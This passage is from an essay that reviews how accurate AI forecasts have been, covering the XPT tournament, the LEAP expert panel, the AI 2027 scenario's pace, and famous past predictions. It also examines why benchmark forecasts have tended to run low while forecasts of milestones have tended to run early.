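| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same language models produced most of the progress, so the four outcomes weren't independent. A forecaster who underestimated those models would have missed all four, which makes the table better evidence of one large mistake than of four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes independence.

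Participants did even worse on spending. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and its chief executive later put the cost at more than $100 million. One argument for a low forecast was that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Experts started with higher forecasts, but the discussions persuaded them to lower their estimates, which made them less accurate.

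When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the change came from slower spending growth. The superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years after 2024, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 1.6 years, though their question covered only image classification.

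The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. One possible reason for the difference is that hydrogen and carbon capture need large-scale construction, while one developer can set a benchmark record with a single model.

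Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't beat extending the trend. That is encouraging for forecasts that extend trends in compute, although FRI notes that the simple rules benefited from many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities.

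### The LEAP panel

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy for new forecasts about once a month. Its early results resemble those of 2022. On one hard coding test, the median forecast was 14%, but the best model scored 33%.

The panel also forecast that the record time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. By May a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes in November 2025, so the experts were expecting almost three doublings in about 13 months. Nearly all of that growth came in the first six months. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.2 months, it will be close to 10 hours by December, about three times the forecast.

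Individual forecasters who try to allow for fast progress have also underestimated it. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra writes that her January forecast of time horizons looked clearly too conservative by early March.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. In the scenario, AI systems outperform the best human programmers by March 2027. The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, later found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It has since put the figure at 70–90%.

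The scenario predicted a superhuman programmer 23 months after publication. If everything in it is delayed in proportion, the programmer arrives after 35 months, in March 2028, at 65% of the predicted pace, and between about June 2027 and January 2028 at 70–90%. That error is much smaller than the errors in the MATH forecasts. But the first year of a scenario is the easiest to predict, and the boldest claims in this one, that AI research speeds up many times over, come later.

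The scenario was also faster than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was 2031 when the scenario appeared, and he moved it to 2033 that July. The group now forecasts an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the group's dates have moved slightly earlier again.

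Older forecasts were wrong by much more. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first defeated the champion in a match 39 years later. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." Neither forecast was based on a measured trend in compute.

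Some more recent forecasts were also wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In 2021 hospitals were still hiring radiologists, although software matched them on some narrow image-reading tests. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start offering robotaxi rides until June 2025, and then only to a limited group in one city.

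Musk made a broader claim in April 2024, when he said, according to Reuters, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year or within two years. The longer deadline passed in April 2026. In October 2026, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed 80% of freelance projects, so the claim was wrong if "smarter" includes doing ordinary jobs. Musk could reply that no human would both win a gold medal in mathematics and write software in dozens of languages.

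### How long-range dates have moved

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this by about 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest.

The wording of the question makes a bigger difference than these shifts. The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same question, and their answer was 2116. A 69-year difference due to wording suggests that many respondents don't have a definite date in mind.

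Metaculus's forecast for the first "weakly general" AI has moved later despite two years of fast progress, to August 2028 in a July 2026 copy of the site's question list. The question's unusual conditions may explain this. One system must do well on school mathematics and a test of language understanding, explore an old video game quickly, and pass a Turing test of the kind used in a competition that no longer takes place. Forecasters therefore also have to predict whether anyone will run the tests.

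Dates of this kind also drift later for a mathematical reason. Suppose forecasters always think that an event has a 25% chance of happening in each coming year. Their median date is always 2.4 years away, so it moves a year later with every year in which the event doesn't happen. If the date stays fixed as time passes, forecasters have come to expect faster progress, and if it moves earlier, as in AI Impacts' surveys, they have changed their minds considerably.

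*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, June 2026) gives LEAP's median date for AGI as 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Under its demanding definition, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median respondent considers 80% likely. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, lower than the 50% that the median date alone would suggest.

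*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys, forecasting platforms and models, and concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. Its definition of AGI requires AI to match people only at *most* economically useful cognitive work, which is one reason its window is earlier than LEAP's median.

Some of these long-range forecasts are also inconsistent within the same group. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year by 2070, but a 3% chance by 2100. Experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Any such year before the 2070 deadline would also count for 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. For such small probabilities, a difference of a few percentage points between two groups means very little.

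### Whether benchmarks and milestones err in opposite directions

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too low, while famous predictions of human-level AI have passed their dates without coming true. People may underestimate future test scores but overestimate what will follow from them.

There is fairly good evidence that benchmark forecasts have usually been too low. They were too low on MATH, on MMLU twice, on all four AI outcomes that FRI highlighted from its tournament, and on LEAP's coding test. Epoch AI's forecast for FrontierMath was also too slow. The clearest exception is the CIFAR-10 robustness test, where progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts were about right in 2023. Morgan Stanley's optimistic forecast of a break in the capability trend, however, didn't come true on Epoch AI's index.

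The choice of questions explains part of this record. Researchers often ask about new benchmarks on which models do badly. When the best score is 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% can be at most about 6 points too high, but almost 90 points too low. The people who write the questions also tend to expect dramatic change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey it examines as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which automated research causes a surge in capability.

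The results also come from a few overlapping groups over five years. Some people took part in both Steinhardt's contest and FRI's tournament, and at least one tournament forecaster cited Steinhardt's results as a reason not to underestimate progress. All the forecasters were surprised by the same things, mainly large language models in 2022 and 2023 and reasoning models after that. Counted as three independent surprises, these would all fall in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The case for a lasting bias is therefore much weaker than the number of missed questions suggests.

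A worse problem with the evidence on milestones is that a forecast that is too late can't be shown to be wrong until AGI arrives. Nearly every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early, but that would be true whatever forecasters' overall bias is. A forecast of AGI in 2090 might be 60 years too late. Cotra's forecast of 2050 may also prove too pessimistic, as may the 1% chance that the tournament's superforecasters gave to the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI exists.

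There is still good reason to expect broad milestones to take longer than test scores suggest. One developer's success is enough to set a benchmark record, but machines cannot do "any work a man can do" until they can do every kind of work. Robotaxis and radiology systems must also handle rare cases safely, and then regulators, hospitals and customers have to accept them. The tournament's forecasts of hydrogen and carbon capture were too optimistic in a similar way.

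But forecasts have not overestimated every kind of economic result. Analysts underestimated the largest technology companies' capital expenditure in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's revenue has run well ahead of a plan that already looked unprecedented. The forecasts that overestimated progress were mostly about AI replacing people or human-driven vehicles. Companies can invest in AI, and even earn revenue from it, before it replaces many workers.

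Vague wording makes all these comparisons less reliable. Negele and colleagues quote Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying in 2025 that AI was expected to "approach human reasoning" the next year. Supporters and critics could disagree about whether this has happened. Even a specific claim can be hard to judge. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed.

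A forecaster's record also depends on who grades it. Kurzweil reported in 2010 that 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 had been correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and judged more than half of them plainly false. The predictions for 2019 were bolder, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a forecaster can claim a very good record by interpreting his own loose wording generously.

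Forecasters who notice a bias can try to correct it, as Steinhardt did after 2022. The correction worked for one year on two benchmarks. It is much less clear that success on such questions is any guide to the accuracy of longer forecasts. In FRI's tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 graded questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks over the rest of the century, so the most accurate forecasters of the next two or three years did not agree on what would come after.
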